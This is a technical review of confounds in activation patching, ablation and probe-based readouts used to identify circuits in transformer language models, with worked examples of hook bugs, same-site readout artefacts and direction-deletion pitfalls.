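# Confounds in causal interventions for identifying circuits in transformer language models

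## Activation patching, ablation and the readout

Mechanistic interpretability studies how neural networks compute their outputs. It is needed because designers specify how a model learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Much of the field looks for circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that, their discoverers claim, carry out particular behaviours.

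Researchers usually find circuits by intervening on a language model's activations. They run the model, overwrite one activation (a vector of numbers computed on the way to the output), let the run finish and measure how the output changes. If it changes a lot, they infer that the component behind that activation matters to the behaviour. This inference can be wrong because the size of the change also depends on how they made the edit, how the rest of the network responded to it, and how they read and scored the result.

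### Inside a transformer

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which still serves as the field's laboratory animal, this vector has 768 numbers. It starts as the sum of an embedding for the token and an embedding for its position. Then come 12 layers, and in each of them two kinds of component read the stream and add something to it:

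x_final = x_start + (sum of all attention head outputs) + (sum of all MLP outputs)

Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the current position and compares it with key vectors from that position and earlier ones. This gives weights that add up to one, which the head uses to average a third set of vectors, the values. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in every layer, and each produces 64 numbers per position. The model's code concatenates the twelve results and multiplies the resulting 768 numbers by a single shared matrix, the output projection. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that this matrix can be split into one block per head, so that the layer's output is a sum of separate contributions. "The output of a head" can therefore mean its 64 numbers before the projection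 or its 768-number contribution after it, and these are different places to make an edit.

An MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the product to the stream.

Heads and MLPs read a normalised copy of the residual stream. GPT-2's layer normalisation subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Some newer models, such as Llama 2, skip the subtraction and divide by the root mean square. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more, and the unembedding matrix turns the result into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Because the stream is a sum, every component contributes directly to the logits,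 but the final normalisation divides all the contributions by the same number, which depends on the whole sum.

A site is the exact activation that a researcher edits or reads. Its full name gives the component, the layer, the token position and the point in the computation. Researchers write heads as "layer.head", both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

### The standard example

The natural next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, called this task indirect object identification (IOI) and identified a circuit for it in GPT-2 small. They generated prompts from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit difference, here logit(Mary) − logit(John). Over 100,000 prompts, the average difference was 3.56, and the model ranked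 the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

That percentage depends on what counts as success. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), a more recent audit of the same model on the same task, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. The figures probably differ because the audit required the right name to score higher than every other token, not just the other name.

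The circuit has 26 heads, and its main path has three steps. At the second "John", duplicate token heads attend to the first "John" and detect the repetition. At the end of the sentence, S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) use that signal to reduce the name mover heads' attention to "John". The name mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy her name into the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the activations of all heads outside the circuit, the logit difference was 0.46 lower than the full model's, so the circuit kept 87% of it. This comparison measures the circuit's faithfulness, which is how closely it reproduces the full model's output on its own.

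Whether a subgraph counts as a circuit depends on how it is tested. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, includes the phrase "under specified interventions" in the definition of a circuit. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, call a sparse subgraph a circuit if it recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance. A tester can keep only the connections that the search selected, or keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. In Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues' experiments, the second rule raised the apparent accuracy of circuits by up to 85 percentage points.

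### Three runs and a recovery score

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with its value from another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) describes it as three passes through the model.

1. In the clean run the model processes the original prompt, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run the model processes a prompt that differs in the respect under study. For the example above, it might end "Mary gave a drink to", which makes John the right answer.
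3. In the patched run the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen site the researcher substitutes the saved clean value. The model then computes everything downstream of that site afresh.

The researcher takes the same metric m from all three, usually the logit difference, and works out what share of the gap the patch has closed:

R = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

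Suppose the clean run gives a logit difference of 3.5 in favour of Mary, the corrupted run gives −3.5, and patching one head brings it to 0.7. Then the recovery is R = (0.7 + 3.5) / (3.5 + 3.5) = 4.2 / 7 = 0.6. With these numbers, the two names are equally probable at R = 0.5, so a patch with a recovery of 0.4 would leave John ahead. Recovery measures where the patched logit difference lies relative to the corrupted and clean values, not the percentage of prompts that the patch repairs.

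R usually falls between 0 and 1, but the formula doesn't restrict it to that range. Wang and colleagues found heads that reliably lower the logit of the correct name. Restoring the clean output of one of these heads lowers the logit for Mary and can make R negative.

A recovery of zero also does not show that a head is irrelevant to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that patching detects only what differs between the two prompts. A head that only signals "a name comes next" would have the same output in both runs above, so patching it would change nothing, even if the model could not do the task without it. Finding such a head requires a corrupted prompt in which no name should follow.

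### What goes in the gap

Ablation, an older and blunter method than patching, removes the information in an activation by replacing the activation with an uninformative value. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the activation's average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation uses its value on another input.

Replacing a head's output with zero is not a neutral intervention. Wang and colleagues note that later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant offset, so zeroing the head removes that offset along with the information. They also found that zeroing gave noisy results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports a related concern that zeros may be values that never occurred in the model's training. It proposes requiring a circuit to stay faithful across a range of replacement values.

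Mean ablation also involves assumptions. A head's mean output over IOI prompts would still encode that *some* name occurs twice, because every prompt in the set repeats a name. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names.

The measured effect of activation patching can depend on how the input is corrupted. Zhang and Nanda tested factual recall in GPT-2 XL by restoring clean MLP activations in corrupted runs. They corrupted the runs either by adding random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name or by swapping the subject for a similar one, such as the Eiffel Tower for the Colosseum. The peak effect in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with swapping. They do not claim that the noise results are illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping gave clearer results.

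The result of a patch also depends on its direction. The three runs above insert a clean value into a corrupted run. This is called denoising, and it tests whether the site is *sufficient* to restore the behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted value into a clean run and tests whether the site is *necessary* to maintain the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy case to show that neither result implies the other. Suppose an output depends on two components, A and B. If it needs both, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone doesn't bring it back because B is still corrupted. If either one is enough, restoring A alone brings the behaviour back, but corrupting A alone does no harm because B is still intact. Patching single components in only one direction will therefore miss one of these arrangements.

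In causal inference, the gap between the two directions is called an interaction effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) shows that it can arise only when some operation that uses the patched output also uses something else that the corruption changed, for instance by comparing two counts. For six heads in the IOI circuit, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to how far the patch moved the head's activation from its clean value.

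### Total and direct effects

After an ordinary patch, the model recomputes everything downstream, so the measurement gives the component's total effect. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through later components. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the logit difference by itself, and a later head takes that output as input and adds another 0.5. The first head's direct effect is 1.0 and its total effect is 1.5. If the later head subtracted 0.7 instead, the first head's total effect would be 0.3, though its direct effect would still be 1.0.

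The S-inhibition heads show that a head's total effect on the output can differ greatly from its direct effect. Wang and colleagues ran the model on clean prompts but replaced the outputs of these four heads with those they produce when Mary and John trade roles. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16. If the swapped prompts on their own would score −3.55, as symmetry suggests, patching four heads moved the logit difference about 95% of the way to its value for the opposite answer. Yet the heads with a large direct effect are all in the last three layers, and none of the four is among them. The S-inhibition heads work almost entirely by changing where the name movers attend.

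There are two common ways to estimate a direct effect. One is to take the dot product of the component's output with the unembedding vector for Mary minus the one for John. The other is path patching, which sends the edited value along chosen connections only. Definitions of a direct effect vary a little between papers. Wang and colleagues, for example, count a route through MLPs as direct if it avoids other attention heads.

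### Where the effect is read

The readout is the quantity the researcher computes from the model after the edit. Output logits are the most common choice. They come at the end of the model's computation, so an edit can change them only through the computation that follows it.

The logit lens applies the unembedding, usually after the final normalisation, to the residual stream at an intermediate layer. This gives the prediction the model would make if it skipped the remaining layers. Ferrando and colleagues caution that in some models the lens fails to give plausible predictions.

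A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, from an activation. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation and that the probe can extract it. Accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model uses that information.

### From edit to claim

In statistics, a confound is a factor that produces an association the analyst attributes to something else. If patients who take a drug are younger than those who don't, their youth may explain their recovery. Activation-editing experiments are less exposed to this problem because the researcher chooses which activation to change. But the edit may change more than the researcher intends, or it may affect the measurement directly. In this report, a confound is anything, other than the component's role in the behaviour, that alters the measured effect.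 A readout confound comes from how the researcher computes the readout.

Between the keyboard and the published conclusion there are six links at which one can enter.

1. Edit: the code may change something other than the component it names, or insert a value that the model would never produce.
2. Propagation: later components respond to the edit, and some make up for the loss (self-repair), so the total effect mixes the component's own contribution with their reactions.
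3. Readout: a lens or probe that reads the edited vector can register the edit even if no later part of the model uses it.
4. Score: the same push of +2 on a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, as Heimersheim and Nanda calculate.
5. Selection: a researcher who picks the components with the largest effects on a set of prompts, and then tests the circuit on those prompts, has secured part of the success in advance (circular analysis).
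6. Claim: the conclusion may go beyond the evidence, as it would have if Bayat Makou and colleagues had taken structural differences among their 75 circuits for a copying task as proof of different mechanisms, when further tests found no reliable sign that the circuits computed different things.

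## When the edit does not change the component it names

To remove an attention head such as 9.6, a researcher has to overwrite the right entries of the right array at the right point in the computation. A mistake often doesn't crash the program. The output still changes, and the researcher attributes the change to a head that the edit may have barely touched.

Researchers usually make these edits with a hook, a function attached to a module (a named part of the network, such as one layer's attention block). In PyTorch, the software library most of these experiments use, a forward hook runs after the module finishes and can overwrite its output. A forward pre-hook runs before the module starts and can overwrite its input. In an example from *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), a forward hook on layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B copies one token's vector from a prompt about the Colosseum into a prompt about the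 Louvre. The model then places the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris.

### Before and after the output projection

GPT-2 small's output projection can mix each head's 64 numbers into all 768 output channels, so no group of 64 channels after the projection belongs to a single head.

An attention block with two heads is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose each head outputs a single number, 3 for head 1 and 1 for head 2, and the output projection has one row per head, (1, 1) and (1, −1). The block's output is

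3 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1) = (3, 3) + (1, −1) = (4, 2)

Suppose the readout is the sum of the two channels, which is 6. The researcher removes head 2 correctly by setting its output to zero before the projection. The block then produces (3, 3), which still sums to 6. Head 2 has no effect on this readout because it adds 1 to one channel and subtracts 1 from the other.

Now suppose the researcher zeroes the second output channel instead, in the belief that it holds head 2. The block's output becomes (4, 0), the sum falls to 4, and head 2 appears to have an effect of 2. In fact the edit removed 3 that came from head 1 and −1 that came from head 2. The same mistake with the first channel understates head 1:

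| | Drop when the edit comes before the projection | Drop when the edit comes after it |
|---|---|---|
| "Head 1" | 6 | 4 |
| "Head 2" | 0 | 2 |

Both columns add up to 6, so when the readout is a plain sum, checking that the separate effects add up to the whole output would not expose the error.

In GPT-2 small, zeroing 64 channels after the projection removes what all twelve heads wrote to those channels, along with part of the projection's bias. It leaves intact what the intended head wrote to the other 704 channels. The code still runs without error because 12 heads of 64 numbers make 768, which is also the width of the residual stream, so the same slice is valid before and after the projection.

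An edit at the correct site needs a more exact description than "we patched the head". Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, specifies that every patch replaces one query head's output before the output projection, at a stated token position, and that the code edits no other head, position or MLP. Patching a query head's output also avoids a complication in newer models, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads but only 8 key-value sets, so replacing a shared value vector would change the values that four query heads use.

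Newer models also lack the numerical coincidence that makes the wrong slice look right in GPT-2. Wessel lists Qwen 3-4B as having 32 query heads of 128 numbers each, or 4,096 numbers before the projection, but a residual stream only 2,560 wide. Cutting the projected output into blocks of 128 therefore gives 20 blocks for 32 heads. The code may still run without crashing, since PyTorch returns an empty slice when both ends of the range lie past the end of the array. "Ablating" any of the last twelve heads would then change nothing, and the researcher would record an effect of zero.

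*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), which patches several Qwen3 models, describes this kind of slicing in its implementation notes as the method for patching single heads. Its reported results do not depend on the slicing, because they come from patching an attention block's entire output, which does not require assigning channels to heads.

### Two hooks on GPT-2 small

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found the faulty hook in an existing implementation that nobody had audited, then measured how much the mistake matters in a trained model, GPT-2 small.

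The task was to copy a word. Each prompt had four common English words, a full stop and the first three words again, as in "apple river chair stone. apple river chair", and the right continuation was the fourth word. Huang generated 200 such prompts and used half of them to compare the hooks. For each of the model's 144 heads, Huang zeroed a 64-number slice in two ways:

- A forward hook on the attention block zeroed the slice in the block's output, after the projection.
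- A forward pre-hook on the output projection zeroed the slice in the projection's input, before the heads mixed.

The effect of a head was the resulting fall in the log-probability of the right word. (Accuracy would have been a poor measure, since the intact model already got 99.5% of the prompts right.)

The two sets of effects were almost unrelated. Across the 144 heads, their correlation was 0.057 and their rank correlation was 0.110. The five most important heads under one hook included none of the five most important under the other. This adds little to the correlations, because two random choices of five heads from 144 would have no head in common about 84% of the time. But a researcher who made this mistake and went on to study the top five would have studied the wrong heads.

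The average disagreement per head was 0.067 nats (natural-log units), or a change of about 6.5% in the right word's probability. The five heads that the correct hook selected had an average effect of 0.412 nats on new prompts, about six times as much, although Huang calls the two comparable in magnitude. The correlations are better evidence than the size of the average disagreement that the hook matters.

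On DistilGPT2, a six-layer model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the two top-five lists again shared no heads. This is a fairly weak replication, because DistilGPT2 is a compressed version of GPT-2 and Huang did not test an unrelated architecture. The algebra holds for any model whose projection mixes heads, but the size of the error depends on the weights. If a projection sent each head's output mainly to the matching channels, the two hooks would give nearly the same results.

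### The wrong layer's contents

A patch can cover the right channels and still insert the wrong vector. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) gave models the same question followed by either a right or a wrong answer, such as "911" or "999" for the number to dial for an ambulance in the US. Marín took the residual stream entering one layer in the right-answer run, copied it into the wrong-answer run at what was meant to be the same layer, and measured the recovery.

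In LLaMA-2 13B the average recovery was about zero at every depth, and in Mistral 7B it was about 0.2. In StableLM-2 1.6B it was 1.13 in the middle layers and 1.01 in the late ones, and it reached 1.38 on easier control questions. In the earlier example with Mary and John, a recovery of 1.38 would mean a patched logit difference of 6.16, compared with 3.5 in the clean run.

Marín traced this to the way the program indexed residual-stream vectors. It saved a list of them, one for each depth, and selected one by its number. For LLaMA-2 and Mistral, the numbers matched the layers where the hook inserted the vectors. StableLM-2's code stores its layers under a different name, and the numbers did not match, so the hook inserted a vector from near the end of the model at every layer.

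A vector from a late layer already contains most of the answer. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), which patches models as they judge syllogisms, omits the final layer from its experiment because replacing the answer token's vector there is close to reading out the other run's logits. With StableLM-2, the faulty index made every layer appear to determine the answer.

Marín excluded StableLM-2 from the causal conclusions, arguing that a valid patch at the first layer cannot recover the answer and that valid recovery cannot exceed 1. The exclusion was sensible, but neither rule holds in general. The recovery formula allows values above 1, and a valid patch at the first layer can recover the answer fully. This happens, for example, when the two prompts differ only in their final token and the patch replaces the whole residual stream at that position. All earlier positions are identical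 in both runs, so from the patched layer onwards the model repeats the right-answer computation exactly. Recovery is then 1 at every layer, including the first, for every question.

If Marín's experiment met those conditions, the warning signs were the departures from 1 and the spread between questions (standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9), not the uniform recovery. But the near-zero averages for LLaMA-2 and Mistral, which Marín kept, would then be just as hard to explain. It is unclear whether the conditions held, because Marín describes the answers as single tokens but gives examples that are whole sentences. The indexing diagnosis is plausible but still untested. Marín changed the code so that the same type of hook both saves and inserts the vector, which guarantees that the two sites match, but had not re-run StableLM-2 with the new code.

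Correct code can also become wrong when a library it depends on changes. In version 4.54 of the transformers library, which most researchers use to load open models, the layers of Llama and Qwen models stopped returning a tuple whose first item was the array of activations and began returning the array itself. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) reports that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments.

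Code that takes the first item of a layer's output used to get the activations for every prompt in the batch, but since the update it gets only those of the first prompt. An instruction to zero entry 5 in every row of that item used to erase token position 5 in all the prompts, and now it erases channel 5 at every position of the first prompt.

### Testing the intervention

Researchers can catch many of these faults with short automatic tests before they run an experiment.

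The most direct test for a head ablation checks that only the requested slice changes. Huang's code builds a small GPT-2, applies the pre-hook and inspects the array entering the output projection. The requested head's values must all be zero, and all other values must be unchanged. The test also confirms that the faulty hook alters the logits while leaving this array untouched, so checking only that the output changes would not have caught the fault.

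The same edit can be checked independently with arithmetic. Multiplying the head's original output by its own block of the projection gives the head's contribution. Subtracting that contribution from the attention block's output should give the same result as the pre-hook, up to rounding. In the two-head example, (4, 2) − (1, −1) = (3, 3).

A further test is to remove the hook and run the model again, which should restore the original output exactly. If it doesn't, a hook is still active or the edit has permanently altered something, and every later measurement includes the effects of an earlier edit. Marín's code guards against leftover hooks by removing each one even when the run fails partway through.

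The standard test for patching replaces an activation with its own value from the same input, which should change nothing. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) did this for one attention head on 320 galaxies, and every prediction stayed exactly the same. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers a model by adding vectors to its activations, prescribes an equivalent test for additive edits. With the hooks on and an edit of zero, the logits must match the unedited model's within a fixed tolerance, or the program aborts the run.

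Self-patching would probably have exposed the StableLM-2 fault, because inserting a run's own near-final vector at an early layer should change the output. But it can't detect a slice taken after the projection, because copying 64 channels of the block's output onto themselves changes nothing, whichever heads those channels came from. A hook that never runs also passes the test. Researchers therefore need a second test, in which they patch in an activation saved from a different prompt and confirm that the chosen site now holds exactly the saved values.

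Each of these tests depends on the researcher's knowledge of the architecture. Someone who believed that a block of output channels was a head could write a test that looks for 64 zeros in the attention block's output, and the faulty hook would pass it. Passing a test on one model also doesn't show that the same indexing works on another. Marín had validated the indexing on the LLaMA-2, Mistral and Llama 3.2 code, but it failed on StableLM-2's. Dumas's library runs its tests whenever it loads a model, and they caught the version 4.54 problem on the day it appeared. They check, among other things, that arrays have the expected shapes, that attention weights add up to one and that interventions affect the output. Dumas describes them as sanity checks, not guarantees of correctness.

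Software tests also cannot show that the edit was sensible. A vector of zeros passes the slice test even if the head never outputs anything like it on real text. The tests also cannot distinguish a head that carries out the copying from one whose removal merely disrupts it. They establish that the program made the requested edit, but any measured effect still has to pass through the rest of the model and the readout.

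## Readouts taken from the edited activation

A probe or lens applied to the edited activation registers the edit before any later component has run, so its output would change just as much if the edit had no effect on those components.

### The same-site algebra

A linear probe multiplies each number in the residual stream by a weight and adds up the results. If the stream is x and the weights are w, the score is w·x plus a constant. Suppose a researcher changes what a component writes, so that the stream becomes x + d. The score then changes by

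w·(x + d) − w·x = w·d

The later layers do not appear anywhere in this expression.

In a simple example, the stream has two coordinates, a probe has w = (1, 0), and the model's output equals the second coordinate. The stream starts at (1, 3), so the probe's score is 1 and the output is 3. An edit of d = (2, 0) moves the stream to (3, 3), which raises the probe's score by 2 and leaves the output at 3. An edit of d = (0, 2) raises the output by 2 and leaves the probe's score at 1. Someone who used the probe's score to judge how each edit affected the output would be wrong in both cases.

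The result is even more predetermined when the researcher edits along the probe's own direction, for example to steer the model towards whatever the probe detects. Then d = αw, and the score changes by α(w·w), which is positive for every positive α. With w = (3, 4) and α = 0.5, the score rises by 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. The result is also fixed when the researcher deletes the direction by subtracting the part of x that lies along w. This makes w·x zero for every input, so the probe can no longer tell inputs apart. A probe with random weights would respond the same way to edits along its own direction.

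Reading the stream at a later layer and the same token position only partly solves the problem. Components add to the stream, so the sum still includes d. The readout changes by w·d + w·r, where r is the change in the total output of the components in between. If the edit does not change their output, r is zero and the readout still changes by w·d. A logit lens behaves similarly, with a token's unembedding vector in place of w, although the final normalisation also rescales the result.

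### A probe for an agent's tool calls

Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, redesigned their experiment after running into this problem. They studied Qwen3-32B acting as a customer-service agent, which looks up and changes orders by calling software tools. Some calls depend on earlier ones, such as when one call returns a customer's ID and a later call passes that ID to another tool.

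They trained a linear probe to detect these dependencies from residual-stream vectors saved at the ends of the two calls. The probe scored a randomly chosen dependent pair higher than a randomly chosen independent pair about 87% of the time. A baseline that used only the calls' positions in the sequence did so 79% of the time.

To test whether this information has any effect, Sun and Kazakov collected 80 pairs of conversations that began with the same sequence of tools but differed in one dependency. They replaced the earlier call's vector at one layer with the matching vector from the other conversation and recomputed the probe's output. At every layer they tested from 14 upwards, the output moved towards the other conversation's dependency. The largest average shift was 0.016, at layer 57, where 97.5% of the pairs moved in the expected direction.

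This test used only saved vectors and the probe's weights, without running the model again. The probe averages each call's vectors over seven layers, so replacing one of the seven changes its score, before conversion to a probability, by w·d/7. Sun and Kazakov call the result partly definitional and say that the probe moves "nearly by construction". The direction of the shift was not guaranteed, since w·d could have been negative. But a shift in the expected direction only confirms that the probe separates the two conversations, which its accuracy had already shown. For the same reason, the peak at layer 57 shows where the saved vectors differ most along the probe's weights, but not where the model uses them.

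The redesigned test did run the model. A hook replaced the earlier call's vector, the model processed the rest of the conversation, and the researchers applied the probe at the end of the later call, which they had not edited. A transformer can move information between token positions only through attention, so a change there has to come from the model's own computation. The results were much less uniform:

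| Patched layer | Shift recomputed from the patched vectors | Shift at the later, unpatched position |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | +0.00005 | −0.0033 (interval includes zero) |
| 41 | +0.00022 | −0.0113 (interval excludes zero) |
| 57 | +0.0160 | +0.0082 (interval excludes zero) |

Only the patch at layer 57 moved the later readout in the expected direction, and it did so in 87.5% of the pairs. The patch at layer 41 moved it in the opposite direction.

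Sun and Kazakov also recorded the agent's next tool call. The agent never switched to the other conversation's call, and the probability of that call barely changed, so the patch did not bring the agent close to switching.

The recomputed probe therefore shows that the two conversations' vectors differ along the probe's weights. The later readout shows that some of this difference reaches another token position when the edit is at layer 57. The agent's tool calls didn't change, so this edit doesn't determine what the agent does next. The agent may still take dependencies into account, because the edit replaced only one vector at one token, and the model could still attend to the tool's original output elsewhere in the conversation.

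The evidence that the information propagates is also weaker than it looks. In a repeat on Llama-3.3-70B, patches at layers 60 and 78 moved the later readout by 0.084 and 0.069, with intervals that exclude zero. But the patch at layer 0, a control meant to have no effect, moved it by 0.080 on average. Its interval was wide enough to include zero, so the control doesn't contradict the claim, but it offers little support for it.

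### Equal lens shifts, unequal effects on the answer

A readout taken downstream of an edit can still be a poor measure of the edit's effect on behaviour. *Gathered, Not Admitted* (Mazaheri, 2026) compared the two directly in Qwen3.6-27B. Each prompt had a table that matched four languages with letters, such as Japanese with K and Swedish with V, followed by a passage in one of the languages. The model had to give the letter for the passage's language without being told which language it was.

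Mazaheri then patched in activations from a prompt whose passage was in another language. Suppose the original passage is Japanese and the donor passage is Swedish. If the patch transfers the language, the model should look up Swedish in the original prompt's table and answer V. The donor prompt's table has its own letters, so the model usually can't produce V by copying the donor's answer.

For the internal readout, Mazaheri used a Jacobian lens, which multiplies an intermediate vector by a matrix that approximates the average effect of the remaining layers, then decodes the result as if it were the final vector. A logit lens omits this multiplication. The readout was the rank of the donor language's name among all 248,320 vocabulary tokens, on a logarithmic scale, so a shift of 1 means about a tenth as many tokens rank above it.

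In 80 trials at layer 39, Mazaheri patched either the whole residual stream, the attention block's output or a single head in that block. The three patches moved the lens readout by similar amounts (1.83, 1.68 and 1.63, respectively). Patching the stream raised the score of the predicted letter, relative to the wrong letters, by 2.56, but patching the attention output raised it by only 0.44 and patching the single head by only 0.35. The model switched to the predicted letter in 29 trials when Mazaheri patched the stream, in one trial with the attention output and in none with the single head.

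The two-coordinate example shows how this can happen. Edits of (2, 7) and (2, 1) change the output of a probe with w = (1, 0) by the same amount, but they change an output that depends on the second coordinate by 7 and 1. At layer 39, the stream contains everything the donor run has computed so far at the patched positions, including much that the lens does not measure.

Mazaheri calls the readout uncalibrated rather than uninformative. Trials with a larger lens shift tended to have a larger change in the answer, with correlations of 0.27, 0.18 and 0.08 for the three patches. All three correlations are weak, and the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation between trials, but two are distinguishable from zero. The readout is uncalibrated because it gave similar readings for very different effects on the answer.

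A separate experiment confirms that the lens picks up something the model uses. Mazaheri removed the donor language's lens direction from the patched stream and counted how often the model still gave the predicted letter. At layer 39 the rate fell by 11 to 19 percentage points, depending on how the prompts were paired, or by between a third and nearly half of its original value. Removing an equally large component along a random direction changed the rate by about one point at most. The lens direction therefore carries part of the effect, but at least half of the effect remains without it.

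The comparison comes from one model, one layer and one pairing of prompts, so the factor of 7.4 is not a general conversion rate. But it is enough to show that the size of a lens shift does not measure the size of a causal effect.

The scale of the lens readout also affects the measured effect of a patch. Mazaheri also expressed ranks as percentiles, which barely distinguish ranks near the top of a large vocabulary. In one prompt, the language's name ranked 1,155th but scored 0.9953 out of 1. On the logarithmic scale, patching the stream at layer 39 had at least 17 times the effect of any patch below the middle layers where the transfer takes place. On the percentile scale, the same data gave ratios of 1.1 to 2.7, none distinguishable from 1.

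### Deleting a direction does not delete the information

Researchers also use probes to choose what to remove. They find the direction that a probe uses, delete it from the residual stream and check whether the model can still do the task. If it can, they may conclude that the model didn't need the information.

In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) tested the assumption behind this conclusion, that the deletion removes the information. The experiments used small four-layer models, including transformers and recurrent networks, trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string of bits has contained an odd number of ones (parity) or how deeply a sequence of brackets is nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the edited activations. In a transformer that tracked brackets, the original and new probes both had an accuracy of 1.000. In a parity model, the original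 probe's accuracy was 0.987 and the new probe's was 0.988. The new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's in 58 of 60 trained models.

Jiang explains this with a stream that holds the same value twice, h = (y, y). If the probe uses the first coordinate, deleting its direction leaves (0, y). The old probe must fail, but a new probe can read y from the second coordinate. The effect on the model's output depends on which copy the later layers use. If they use the second, the output doesn't change, even though the model depends on y completely. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the information is unused.

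If the later layers use the first copy, the output breaks even though y is still available in the stream. Jiang therefore argues that a large drop in performance is no better as evidence that the model needs the information. Jiang is right about the information, but deleting random directions with similar variance barely reduced these models' performance, so the later layers did depend on the particular direction that the probe found.

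For a more thorough deletion, the researcher fits a probe, deletes its direction, fits another probe to what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than chance. Jiang reports that deleting one direction reduced accuracy by 0 to 4.9% on parity and on a task that involves composing permutations. An appendix gives drops of 19% and 32% for two of the parity models, so the near-zero figures may depend on the protocol. Repeated deletion removed 78% to 98% of the models' above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of model and task. Deleting the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

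Repeated deletion removed well over half of the 128 available directions in most of the models, and many runs reached the limit of 100 deletions before the probes fell to chance. It also removes only what a linear probe can find. If the stream holds a random sign a and the product a × y, y can't be determined from either number alone, but a later layer can recover it by multiplying them. One parity model still worked perfectly after repeated deletion had reduced new linear probes to chance. It may have used a nonlinear code or recovered the answer from other positions.

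Probe accuracy is also a poor guide to where a deletion will do damage. In Pythia-160M, a 12-layer transformer that Jiang fine-tuned to track brackets, the probe was most accurate (98.8%) at the last layer. Deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7 (counting from zero), where it lowered accuracy by an average of 30 percentage points.

### When the output itself is a same-site readout

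Output logits usually avoid the problems of an internal readout, but not when the patch comes after the last layer. Jiang patched Mamba-130M, a 24-layer model that passes information along the sequence through a recurrent state instead of attention. Jiang replaced the stream at the position where the model gives its answer. When the patch came after the last layer, recovery was exactly 1.000 on both tasks with every random seed.

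Only the final normalisation and the output matrix come after that site, and both work on one position at a time. Patching in the clean vector therefore always produces the clean logits and a recovery of 1. The same holds for a transformer. The result confirms that the hook works, but it would be the same whatever the model had learned.

When the patch was applied one layer earlier, recovery was 0.975 on parity and 0.984 on brackets. These figures are informative because one more layer had to combine the patched vector with the corrupted run's history and could have changed the answer.

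### Features that move the probe and features that move the answer

The way a researcher chooses what to remove can also make an edit favour the probe. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". They split the activation with a sparse autoencoder, a network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a dictionary of 16,384.

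They ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used the size of w·d, where w is the probe's direction and d is the feature's. The second used the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False", which estimates how sensitive the answer is to each feature. They called features near the top of both rankings "shared" and features near the top of only the first "probe-only".

Removing probe-only features changed the probe's score by 24%, compared with 5% for the same number of shared features. But removing probe-only features flipped the model's answer on only 6% of statements, while removing shared features flipped it on 13% to 27%, depending on how many were removed. Removing random features flipped it on about 1%. The large effect on the probe is expected from the algebra, because the researchers selected probe-only features for a large w·d.

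The gap in behaviour was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features still flipped more answers than probe-only features (12.2% versus 8.5%), but the probe-only features clearly had an effect too.

It would also be wrong to conclude that the probe's direction has no influence on the model. Deleting the whole direction flipped 18.1% of answers. Comparisons between sets of 16 features show that a large effect on the probe can go with a large or a small effect on the answer:

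| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative change in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's score, including how strongly each feature fires | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Chosen by w·d alone | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Chosen by gradient alone | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

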